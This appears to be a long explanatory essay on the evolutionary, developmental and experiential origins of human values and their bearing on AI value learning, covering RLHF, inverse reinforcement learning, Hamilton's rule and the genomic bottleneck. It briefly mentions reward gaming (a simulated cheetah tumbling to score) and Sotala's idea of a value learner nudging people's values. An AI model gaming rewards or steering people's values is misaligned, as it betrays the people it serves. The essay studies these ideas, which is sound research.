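# Where human values come from, and what that means for AI systems that learn them

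## What are human values, and why would their origin matter to an AI that learns them?

A human value is a lasting disposition to treat some things as better than others, for example honesty as better than lying. Philosophers, biologists and psychologists have long disagreed about why people have the values they do. Many AI researchers now want AI systems to learn what people value and act on it. How well a system can learn these values may depend on how people came to have them, so the disagreement now has a practical side.

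One value that most people share is caring whether a stranger's child gets hurt. A woman who sees an unknown toddler wander towards a busy road will feel alarm, and she will probably run to help. Would she still care if she had different genes, or if other people had raised her in another country or century? Would she care if chance events, in her life or in the growth of her brain before birth, had gone differently?

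An evolutionary account attributes human values mostly to genes. Ancestors who protected children left more descendants, so people today inherit brains that find a child's distress hard to bear. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes inherited reactions like this as substitutes for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

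A developmental account traces values to childhood and culture. Children learn what to value from their parents, friends and customs, so a girl who grows up among people who care little about outsiders may care less about an outsider's child.

According to an experiential account, a person's values come mainly from learning during their own life. In a brain or a machine, reward is a signal that strengthens the thoughts or actions that led to it. Someone who has often felt good after comforting a child may come to care about children, first because of the feeling and later for the children's own sake.

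On a random-preference account, much of what a person values has no deeper explanation than luck, such as how some neurons happened to connect or which friend she met first. For example, Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, raises the possibility that the order in which someone thinks through several moral dilemmas might determine her conclusions.

These accounts can all be partly true of the same value. Genes could supply the rewards that a child learns from, and culture could determine which experiences the child has. The accounts differ over how much each part matters, and therefore over how closely values depend on human nature, meaning the traits that nearly all humans develop across ordinary environments because of their shared biology. An account ties a value strongly to human nature if it implies that the woman would have come to care about the toddler after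 almost any ordinary upbringing and run of luck. It ties the value weakly if a different village or teacher could easily have left her indifferent.

The answer to the question about genes depends on which genes replace hers. With a codfish's genes, she would not care about the toddler, but this shows only that the value depends on some human biology. Swapping her genes for her neighbour's might change nothing, even if the value comes almost entirely from genes that all humans share.

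### Value learning and its two main methods

A preference is narrower than a value. It ranks one option over another, and people reveal it in what they choose or say. When the woman runs to the toddler and misses her bus, she shows a preference. The value behind it lasts longer and applies to situations she has never faced.

Value learning means having an AI work out what people value from evidence, instead of writing the values down for it. Nate Soares set out the problem in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The worry, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), is that a superintelligent machine will do what it was programmed to do, which may not be what its makers intended. One reason to expect this mismatch, from Heylighen, is that people rely on most of their values without noticing them, so nobody can list them all. King Midas, for example, asked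 that everything he touched turn to gold and did not think to exclude food.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, the rule that decides how much reward each situation gives, and the machine learns which actions bring in the most. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes somebody's behaviour, assumes that she is doing well according to a reward function it cannot see, and searches for one that would make her behaviour the best available. If she keeps giving up her time to help children, a reward function that puts a high score on children's safety will fit, but so will one that puts a high score on being seen to help. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

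In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After many such comparisons, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will pick. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model therefore learns from a prediction of what certain raters would approve of. In many newer versions, other AI systems do some or all of the rating.

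The word "reward" causes trouble in both methods. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) complain that AI researchers use it variously for a signal that drives learning, the desirability of a thing in itself, and a goal. Sotala distinguishes reward from value as reinforcement learning theory does. Reward is what arrives now, while the value of a situation is the reward one can expect to follow from it. Both differ from a value in the everyday sense. A warm feeling may have taught the woman to care about children, but it doesn't follow that the feeling is what she cares about. If it were, a pill that produced the feeling would satisfy her as well as a rescue would.

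### What researchers mean by "human values"

Much of the research on aligning AI with human values includes no definition of them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how common this omission is. They began with four heavily cited papers on training models with human feedback and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept the 94 that discussed value alignment more than in passing. Two team members read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it.

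Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, even though papers with only a passing interest in them had already been excluded. Preferences were used in place of values in 82%, while 9% started from principles. Some 91% did not specify which group of people's values they meant. Only 29 of the 94 gave the number of people who had rated a model's answers, and that number was usually under a hundred. Ouyang and colleagues did specify a group in one of the founding papers. They wrote in 2022, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

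These percentages should be discounted somewhat. All four starting papers use comparisons between a model's outputs, so a sample of the papers that cite them was bound to include many that rely on preferences. Smart and colleagues also put overall agreement between readers at around 85%, but their figures for the separate questions average nearer 70%. Agreement was good on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles (about 86%) and fair on whether it defined value at all (75%). It was only 51% on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so their finding that 53% of papers treat values as fixed is hard to rely on. Still, their main complaint is common. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, partly because researchers use the phrase "value alignment" so imprecisely.

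Some people leave the term open on purpose. Burns and colleagues, in a 2023 paper from the sample, assume that nobody has to settle the philosophy of human values before aligning a very capable model well enough to avoid catastrophe. Writers online also disagree about whether to use the phrase at all. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* objects that it blurs what people prefer with what is morally good, and that it hides which people are meant. *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug* replies that a vague placeholder keeps newcomers from arguing over which values to choose when the hard part is getting an AI to pursue any chosen target. That seems a fair defence for someone working on how to control an AI, but a weaker one for someone building a value learner, who needs some idea of what it should learn.

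The usual working definition of a person's values, borrowed from economics, is her ranked preferences, which a single scale of utility can summarize. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this leaves out the most useful part, which is why she prefers one option to another. People form preferences from reasons, using concepts like honesty, health or beauty that both describe a thing and judge it. In their model, a person first evaluates the options under several such concepts, then weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then decides. An AI system that learns only from her decisions will struggle to predict what she would want in a situation it hasn't seen.

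Sometimes a person weighs two options and cannot rank them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the case of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equal, but a utility function must either rank them or score them equally. Such cases also occur outside philosophy. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

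An economist could reply that the model can include the reasons too, with honesty and the rest as features that the utility function adds up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this reply and agree that utility functions are useful because they are compact. But they object that adding up the features still forces every value onto one scale, and that many of these concepts are hard to turn into features. For instance, to judge whether an action was helpful, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do.

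Sotala was also dissatisfied with preferences, for reasons drawn from psychology. In one test, children point at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway. A learner that infers values from choices would conclude that they want fewer treats. Another example is American law, which once gave landowners unlimited rights to the space above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court limited that right, presumably because landowners lost little and travellers gained a great deal. An AI could not work that out from a list of preferences alone.

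Sotala proposes instead that human values are mental representations with an emotional tone. Over a lifetime, the brain forms concepts that group situations in which the person has been rewarded. These concepts take on a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and the person comes to value what they represent for its own sake. The feeling varies with circumstances, so a familiar street can seem repellent to someone walking alone at night. The woman's value would then be something like the concept of a child in danger and the dread attached to it. The brain handles wanting and liking by separate processes, and Sotala acknowledges that basing the definition mainly on liking rests on an intuition about which matters more. Sotala also acknowledges that the theory, as of 2016, was too loose to yield new predictions.

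Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory uses the word "value" more broadly. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, any influence on decisions counts as a value if past reward has built it up and certain contexts activate it.

How designers define values can change what an AI does. Consider a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes, wishes he didn't want them, and lights one after every meal. If values are the preferences that choices reveal, he values smoking. Under shard theory, the craving would also count, but only as one of several influences, which could include his wish to stop. Sotala would give the craving less weight because the man no longer enjoys smoking. Depending on the definition, an AI built to serve his values might fetch the cigarettes or help him quit.

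### Cause, content and merit

Sotala's definition of a value and shard theory's both include a theory of origin, in which past reward created the value. This makes it easy to confuse what caused a value with what the value is about, or with whether anyone ought to follow it.

Moral foundations theory, which Sotala draws on, traces people's concern about harm to an adaptation for looking after their own offspring. If that is correct, it explains what caused the woman's concern, but it doesn't make that concern a secret concern for her genes. The toddler is not hers, and she would run just as fast after someone had explained the biology to her. The evolutionary origin also doesn't show whether the concern is a good one, since hostility to outsiders could have just as long an evolutionary history.

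Knowing where a value came from may help an AI predict how it applies in unfamiliar situations. With enough evidence about what people choose and say, an AI might not need that history, just as a translator can render a word correctly without knowing its etymology. But the evidence mostly covers familiar situations, and several different values may fit it equally well. The woman's concern would look the same at the roadside whether it was mainly an inherited reaction to the sight and sound of a distressed child or mainly a principle her parents taught her. The inherited reaction may not extend to a child who suffers quietly on another continent, while the principle probably does.

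Sotala therefore suggests that a learner first map a person's sources of reward, such as food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions, and then work out which concepts have become emotionally charged through them. Another approach may require less knowledge of how a person's values formed. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that values have a rational structure, so a learner could infer some values from others as well as from behaviour.

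The causes of human values also bear on what an AI should aim at, though less directly. If nearly everyone would come to care about strangers' children after any ordinary upbringing, an AI that protects those children does little to favour one group's values over another's. If the concern depends on where and when a person grew up, somebody has to decide whose upbringing counts. If it depends on luck, it is less obvious why an AI should preserve it exactly as it finds it. An AI that talks with people every day will also help shape their values. Sotala even considers letting a value learner nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, provided that people approve of the nudging by their present values.

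The origin of human values affects how much of the human process a machine would need in training. If people get their values chiefly by learning from a handful of inborn rewards, engineers could try to arrange something similar. If the values depend on a long history of selection that no laboratory will repeat, then reproducing a human childhood without the genes would leave out most of what produces them. Heylighen thinks language models bypass both processes, because they pick up human values, along with human knowledge, from the text people write.

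## How could natural selection have produced human values?

Natural selection happens wherever organisms reproduce, offspring inherit their parents' traits, and random changes sometimes alter what they inherit. Most of these changes do harm or make no difference. A few lead an organism to leave more descendants, and these spread over the generations until nearly every member of the species has them. Although the process has no foresight or goals, it has produced animals that have goals, and few of those goals are about leaving descendants. People care, for example, about warmth, friendship, music and the safety of a stranger's child.

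### Why animals pursue proxies for fitness

An organism's inclusive fitness is its success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that its relatives carry. Even the best-adapted animal probably would not want to maximize this, because an animal cannot observe its own fitness. If eating a certain berry leads to fewer great-grandchildren, the evidence arrives after the animal is dead. To work out the effect in advance, it would have to predict the weather, diseases and its rivals' behaviour for years ahead. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a founding text of evolutionary psychology, doubt that any computational system could have a goal like leaving as many offspring as possible. They expect more immediate goals, such as protecting an infant or staying warm. An animal can pursue warmth because it can tell at once whether it is cold.

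Suppose some animals in a population dislike bitter tastes more than others. Bitter plants are often poisonous, so these animals are less likely to die young and they leave more offspring, who inherit the dislike. After enough generations, nearly the whole species spits out bitter berries, although no animal knows anything about poison. Donald Campbell, who founded the field of evolutionary epistemology, called a trait like this dislike a vicarious selector because it substitutes for natural selection.

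In Heylighen's version of the idea, such selectors form layers. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can also imagine the pain will walk round the bush. In humans the upper layers include learned associations, beliefs and social norms. The layers do not combine into a single score, so a person can feel torn between two goods. They are also sometimes wrong, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous. Selection corrects an error only if the error reduces the number of descendants by enough over enough generations, and it cannot prepare animals for conditions that have not arisen yet.

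Tooby and Cosmides therefore describe organisms as executing adaptations, not as maximizing fitness. To explain why Susan salts her eggs, they would ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how well that mechanism suited the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. They see no point in asking how the salt will help her reproduce. Similarly, an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, argues that human taste buds suited a life of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now live with cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

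Contraception is the standard example of the gap between what people desire and what leads them to reproduce. When sex regularly led to pregnancy, sexual desire was a good enough proxy for reproduction. A couple who use contraception can satisfy the desire without having children, and they may not feel they have made a mistake, even if they know why the desire evolved. Selection still continues. If some people want children for their own sake and that wish is partly genetic, it should become more common where contraception is easy to get, but this would take many generations.

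### Simulations of evolved reward

If proxies are only a second-best substitute for fitness, an animal rewarded directly for fitness should do better. Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this with simulated agents in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Each agent lived on a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water, and these corners varied between simulated worlds. The agent's fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat.

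The agent learned from reward alone. Each reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions and measured how much fitness an agent collected with each over a life of 75,000 steps. Some of the functions were fitness-based, meaning reward depended only on hunger.

Many other reward functions beat the best fitness-based one, and all of them penalized thirst. The winner gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04. (It gave positive rewards when the agent wasn't hungry, but the agent was hungry most of the time.) A large penalty for thirst backfired because the agent then spent too much time drinking and too little eating.

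The penalty helped because the agents' lives were short. An agent rewarded only for eating has to discover that a drink many steps earlier made the meal possible. With unlimited time it would learn this, and the fitness-based reward would be enough. The thirst penalty gives it immediate feedback that something is wrong. The reward function captures only what all the worlds have in common, so the agent still has to learn what differs between them, such as where the water is.

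In a second experiment the food was in boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. The agent spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, and by the time food appeared it had already learned how to open them.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reported a larger advantage. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, but the bird's learning method could not represent this, so the bird kept expecting worms where it had found them before. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function put nearly seven times as much weight on doing things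 the bird had not done recently as on eating, and with it the bird ate about 409 worms.

These results show that rewarding something other than fitness can produce more fitness than rewarding fitness itself when the learner has a short life or a poor understanding of its world. They do not show that human curiosity evolved this way, because the researchers defined fitness as food eaten, chose which features the reward could depend on, and searched through possible rewards without simulating evolution. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) is closer to biology. Its agents inherit reward functions, must keep up their energy to stay alive, and have more children if they live longer.

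### How concern for others can evolve

It is easy to see why selection would favour a dislike of thirst. Concern for other people is harder to explain, because helping someone costs time, food or safety. The biologist William Hamilton worked out one solution in 1964. A gene that makes its carriers help relatives can spread because the relatives may carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

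*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of surviving offspring the helper loses by helping, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share a gene with the helper through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose a woman shares her food in a famine, and on average she raises one fewer surviving child as a result, while her sister raises three more. Then *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for sharing with sisters will spread. If she shares with a cousin instead, *rb* is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and the gene will die out. The cousin would have to raise more than eight extra children for the gene to spread. For a stranger, *r* is about zero, so no benefit is large enough.

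People share food without doing this calculation. Selection has again produced a proxy for it, such as affection for the people one grew up with. That affection can extend to people who are not relatives, as it does between adopted siblings.

Helping non-relatives can evolve if they help in return. Suppose two people can help each other each time they meet, and that the helper loses 1 and the other person gains 3. If there is a 50% chance of another meeting after each one, they will meet twice on average. If both keep helping, each gains 2 per meeting, or 4 in total. A cheat who accepts help and gives none gains 3 once and then loses the partner, so a helper does better. If the chance of another meeting is only 20%, they meet 1.25 times on average, so helpers gain 2.5 and a cheat does better. In general, helping is better when *wb* > *c*, where *w* is the chance of another meeting, *b* is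 what the recipient gains and *c* is what the helper loses. This is Hamilton's rule with *w* in place of relatedness.

The return for helping may also come from someone other than the person helped. If people hear how others behave, a helper gains a reputation, and strangers may later help her because of it. People also choose whom to hunt with, trade with and marry, and they tend to choose generous partners. This might explain why concern for others is often sincere. Someone who checks for witnesses before rescuing a toddler is a less reliable friend than someone who goes to help immediately. If other people can tell the difference often enough, selection will favour sincere concern.

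None of this requires the woman at the roadside to expect a reward. Her concern may not have evolved for strangers. Like moral foundations theory, *Social interdependencies* starts from parents' care for their offspring, which evolution later extended to other members of the group. PhilPapers' *evolution of morality*, a guide to the research, lists other possible explanations, including sexual selection, cultural group selection and accident.

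### Mammalian values, human thought and culture

If some moral concern grew out of parental care, part of human morality is much older than humans. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2017) divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the clinician Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief at separation, and play. These systems depend mainly on brain regions beneath the cortex, which differ less between species than the cortex does.

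In the woman's case, the care system would make her feel alarm, human cognition would let her foresee what a car could do, and cultural history might lead her to believe that every child matters equally. Sarma and Hay hope that an AI that starts with a rough model of the mammalian part of human values could learn the rest from fewer examples. They also suggest that some apparent conflicts of values are really conflicts between positions. For example, if one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, they may discover that the first wants spice and the second wants noodles, and that both would be happy with Thai.

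That hope seems too general. Two people who both want to lead the same group fight because they have the same underlying value. The division also has no obvious place for motives that evolved only in humans. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, offer an alternative that includes them. It starts with the reward systems of all mammals, adds human elaborations such as group membership, storytelling and gift-giving, and ends with what people have concluded by thinking about their values. They warn that many findings in biology and psychology may not replicate, and propose repeating the most important studies first. Neither paper measures how much of any value comes from each part.

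### Did moral judgment evolve, or did moral rules?

People who say that morality evolved may mean that the capacity to judge actions right or wrong evolved, or that particular moral norms did. Ayala (2010), in *The Difference of Being Human*, accepts the first claim and largely rejects the second. He compares morality with language, since human biology explains why people can speak but not which language they speak.

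Ayala, a biologist, thinks moral judgment requires the abilities to foresee the consequences of an action, evaluate them, and choose between actions. All three come with high intelligence. He thinks selection favoured intelligence for other uses, such as making tools, and moral judgment was a by-product. In his view, moral norms came from culture, although he accepts that inherited tendencies such as parental care influence them.

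Darwin had drawn a similar distinction in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He expected any social animal to develop a conscience once it became intelligent enough, but not necessarily a human one. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Bee sisters are unusually closely related, sharing 75% of their genes, compared with the 50% that a parent shares with its offspring, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology*.

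Ayala's two claims leave open the possibility that selection made some norms easier to adopt than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* discusses whether evolved emotions still influence what people judge to be right. Parental love, for example, could make a duty to one's own children feel obvious in almost any society, whereas no comparable emotion supports a rule like driving on the left. So evidence that the capacity for morality evolved doesn't establish where any particular norm came from, and norms could vary across societies even if biology influenced them.

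### Objections and replies

According to *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, researchers usually start with a problem that human ancestors probably faced. They infer what mental mechanism would have solved it, then test the predictions against data and rival explanations. Critics, most famously the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, object that researchers rarely use tests that a hypothesis could fail. Ancestral benefits are certainly easy to invent. If people were indifferent to strangers' children, someone could explain that as a way of saving effort.

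*Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), a biologist's post on Why Evolution Is True, defends the field but agrees that much of it consists of untestable stories and that samples are often too small. It rejects the philosopher Subrena Smith's argument that the whole project is impossible, partly because it would be odd if selection had shaped human bodies but not behaviour. That is a good reason to think that selection influenced human values somehow, but it does little to support any particular hypothesis about how.

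*Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?* replies that the hypotheses are hard but not impossible to test. It reports on 104 papers that two leading journals published in 2013. Only 17% reasoned from the problems of ancestral hunter-gatherers, while about 80% tested hypotheses drawn from general evolutionary principles. Some of these hypotheses make risky predictions. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, trace both family love and incest avoidance to mechanisms for recognizing kin. If a single mechanism does both jobs, whatever makes a girl treat a boy as her brother should increase both her affection for him and her aversion to sex with him, even if they are not related. This prediction does not follow from the usefulness of family love alone.

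A harder problem is how little we know about the past. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011) point out in *Darwin in Mind* that selection has changed many human genes recently, so adaptation to Pleistocene conditions cannot explain everything. They add that people partly create the environments they adapt to, and that experiments often favour general learning over specialized mechanisms. An evolutionary psychologist can reply that we do know some of the problems our ancestors faced, since they all had to find food, find mates and raise children. That is enough to support a hypothesis about parental love. But to support one about fairness to strangers, we would need to know how often people met strangers and what happened when they did, and fossils provide little evidence of that.

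Even perfect knowledge of the past might not be enough to predict human values, because the same pressures can lead to different values. In the simulation with food and water, many different reward functions beat the fitness-based ones. Writers on human evolution also draw opposite conclusions from the same theory. Heylighen infers from competition for resources that selection promotes selfishness and a drive to dominate, while *Social interdependencies* infers a sense of obligation from the need to care for the young. People may well have inherited both, but the theory doesn't predict how much of each.

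Tooby and Cosmides argue that human values vary because a universal mechanism responds differently to different local conditions, as the capacity for language produces English in one child and Kikuyu in another. If so, variation between cultures isn't evidence against a shared human nature. But a shared human nature may then be impossible to disprove, because it would fit both uniform and varied behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides themselves ask researchers to specify the mechanism, the conditions and how the two interact. Many hypotheses about values don't specify these in advance, which they would need to do to be testable.

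### Which values does evolution tie most closely to human nature?

Tooby and Cosmides see a very strong link between human nature and values, though mostly at the level of mechanisms. In a 2015 chapter, they propose that people have perhaps thousands of evolved concepts, such as "my child", "cheater" and "enemy", although other researchers doubt that genes can specify so much. Ayala sees an equally strong link between human nature and the capacity for moral judgment, but only a weak one between human nature and most norms.

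The case that natural selection produced human values is strongest for those that directly affected survival or reproduction in every generation and place, such as the badness of pain, hunger and loneliness, and love for one's own children. Growing up in a different village would hardly have changed these values. Concern for strangers is less directly tied to survival and reproduction, because the benefits of helping depended on who was watching and whether people would meet again. *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* discusses a theory by Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell in which the evolved moral capacity extends to outsiders only under suitable social conditions. The woman would probably have felt something for the toddler wherever she lived, but where she lived could have affected whether she thought she owed the child anything.

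Evolution is least able to explain values that did not affect how many descendants people had, or that concern things their ancestors never encountered. Selection could not have favoured an opinion about copyright or the right way to address a judge. Tooby and Cosmides count religions, fashions and complex institutions among the by-products of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes. These mechanisms might explain why people everywhere form groups and defend their group's rules, but not why one group forbids pork and another beef.

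## How much of a value can genes specify?

Even if natural selection favoured people who feared death, genes would still need some way to build that fear into a brain. A newborn has no concept of death. Children form one over several years, from dead birds, funerals and what adults tell them, and some pattern of connections in each child's brain comes to represent it. To make the child afraid of death in particular, genes would have to attach fear to a pattern that did not exist when the brain first formed.

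Alex Turner, who co-developed shard theory, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot directly specify most of what people value.

### Turner's argument

Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle with the human brain that engineers face with AI. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. They could try to write a reward function that counts the trees in the AI's world model, its learned picture of how things are and what will happen next. But they have to write it before training, when the AI has no concept of a tree, and they cannot predict which parts of the network will come to represent trees, or how.

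The argument has three premises. People learn concepts like death during their lives. These concepts form in places in the brain that nobody could predict from the genes, since even the broad region that handles language varies from person to person. And a circuit that genes build in advance can respond only to signals from a predictable place. If all three are true, genes cannot build a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death. The same goes for thoughts about one's family, gaining power or cheating on a partner.

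Nerve cells from the eye lead to much the same places in everyone, so Turner accepts that genes could connect a crude detector for cute faces to those cells and have it trigger reward. Genes also influence every adult concept indirectly, much as engineers influence everything a network learns by choosing its training method and data.

In an appendix, Turner lists three possibilities and argues that at least one must be true:

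1. Engineers can solve the problem of finding learned concepts in an AI, and evolution has already solved it in the brain.
2. Evolution solved it in a way that engineers cannot copy.
3. Genes cannot directly refer to most of the concepts that people care about.

Turner favours the third. One objection is that concepts could form in predictable places relative to each other, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people a little further on. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organized very differently, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people care about others. One reader responded that nobody knows how the brain's physical layout relates to its computations, so the relevant circuit might survive the change. That seems fair, and it makes the evidence from blindness suggestive at best.

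Turner does not rule out genetic access to concepts. In the essay, Turner first gave about a 4% chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought, then raised it to 8% after a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, and later lowered it to 3%. The last change came partly from Lehrman's 1950s critique of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who thought that chicks peck by instinct. Lehrman cited research that traced the pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. The critique is a good warning against using "innate" as an explanation, but it offers little evidence about whether genes can locate a concept.

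### Replies to Turner

One critic commenting on Turner's essay thinks evolution avoided the problem. Animals had circuits for controlling hunger, fear and other bodily states long before they had a cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of human thinking. When the cortex evolved, it learned partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts were tied to the older circuits from the start. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off bodily fear. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the connection gives genes access to abstract concepts.

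Another reply is that genes could pick out a concept by its associations. Death, for example, follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves those who die unable to act. A circuit could search for the neurons that fit enough of these clues, wherever they were in the brain. Defenders of Turner's view answered that children often have to be told that death is bad, which would be odd if the aversion were built in. They also pointed out that anyone who wants to see her children grow up already has a reason to avoid dying.

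A third group of critics thinks that genes use crude stand-ins. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, discusses the classic example of young geese. During a period of about three hours on the day after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and then follows it around. The object is almost always its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Genes do not need to specify what the mother looks like if they supply a rough detector and a time for learning. Turner accepts this example because a mother goose is visible. Being cheated has no characteristic look, so it is harder to say what its stand-in could be.

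Some of this disagreement is about what counts as specifying something directly. One commenter proposed a better question, which is whether a genetic change could alter how people think about seeking power and nothing else. If it could, genes would have fine control over that value, even if the mechanism were indirect. But it would be hard to show that nothing else had changed.

### How much information can the genome hold?

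A separate limit on genes is how much information they can carry. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, each occupied by one of four chemical letters. Two bits are enough to distinguish four letters, so the genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or roughly as much as an old compact disc, according to *Lost in translation*. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if one bit were enough to describe each synapse, the genome would be far too small:

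10¹⁴ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 17,000

Listing the brain's connections would take 17,000 times as much information as the genome contains, even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the connections of the cortex alone would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is 100,000 to a million times more than the genome can hold. By contrast, the tiny worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so there are 302 × 302, or about 91,000, possible connections between them. Its genome of about 2 × 10⁸ bits could list them all some 2,000 times over.

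These figures show that human genes cannot specify the brain connection by connection. We cannot infer from this how much of the brain's wiring people learn, because a short rule can produce a large network. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to the compressed representation inside a generative AI model, which can be used to generate a new picture without containing a description of it.

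A reward function can also be short. The best one in Singh and colleagues' simulation of food and water consisted of four numbers. Suppose genes gave the human reward function 1,000 innate drives, such as pain being bad, and each took 10,000 bits to describe. The total would be 10 million bits, or about one six-hundredth of the genome. The genome therefore has plenty of room for rules about what is rewarding, but not for a list of everything in a particular person's life that will turn out to be rewarding.

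### Squeezing a network through a genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck. In the 2024 paper, Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small artificial genome could produce a network that performs well before it learns anything. They used a large neural network as the brain and much smaller ones as the genome. Each small network took the labels of two neurons in the large one and calculated how strongly to connect them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small networks to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from them, and repeated the cycle.

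One task was to recognize handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 parameters (adjustable numbers), and the small networks had 1,973 in total, 322 times fewer. The rebuilt network identified 94% of digits correctly with no further training. A random network would get 10% right and a fully trained one about 98%. With 1,038-fold compression, the rebuilt network still got 79%. On colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training. In a video game, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

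Compression sometimes led to better behaviour. Shuvaev and colleagues rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward quickly. Without compression, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide along on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally from the first attempt, and it adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. They think the bottleneck keeps useful general patterns and discards quirks. But a network that had inherited its connections from the digit task learned to recognize clothes slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections. In a follow-up on two other tasks, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks built through the bottleneck performed as well as directly trained ones and had much more compressible connections.

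The experiments are good evidence that a skill can fit into a small genome, but even 3,500-fold compression is far less than the cortex would need. The researchers also copied what each network had learned back into its genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

For values, the labels matter more. In the digit task, each input neuron's label gave its position in the image, so the artificial genome always had information about where each input would arrive. Turner already accepts that genes can attach circuits to the eye. The experiments did not test whether a genome can locate a concept that forms later in an unpredictable place.

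### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes accepts Turner's premise that concepts form in unpredictable places, but thinks the brain can still connect innate drives to them. He calls the question of how it does this the symbol grounding problem. Suppose an acquaintance says something about politics that implies her listener is stupid. The listener needs learned concepts of politics, grammar and the acquaintance herself to understand the insult. Yet the remark hurts immediately, so something must connect those concepts to an innate reaction.

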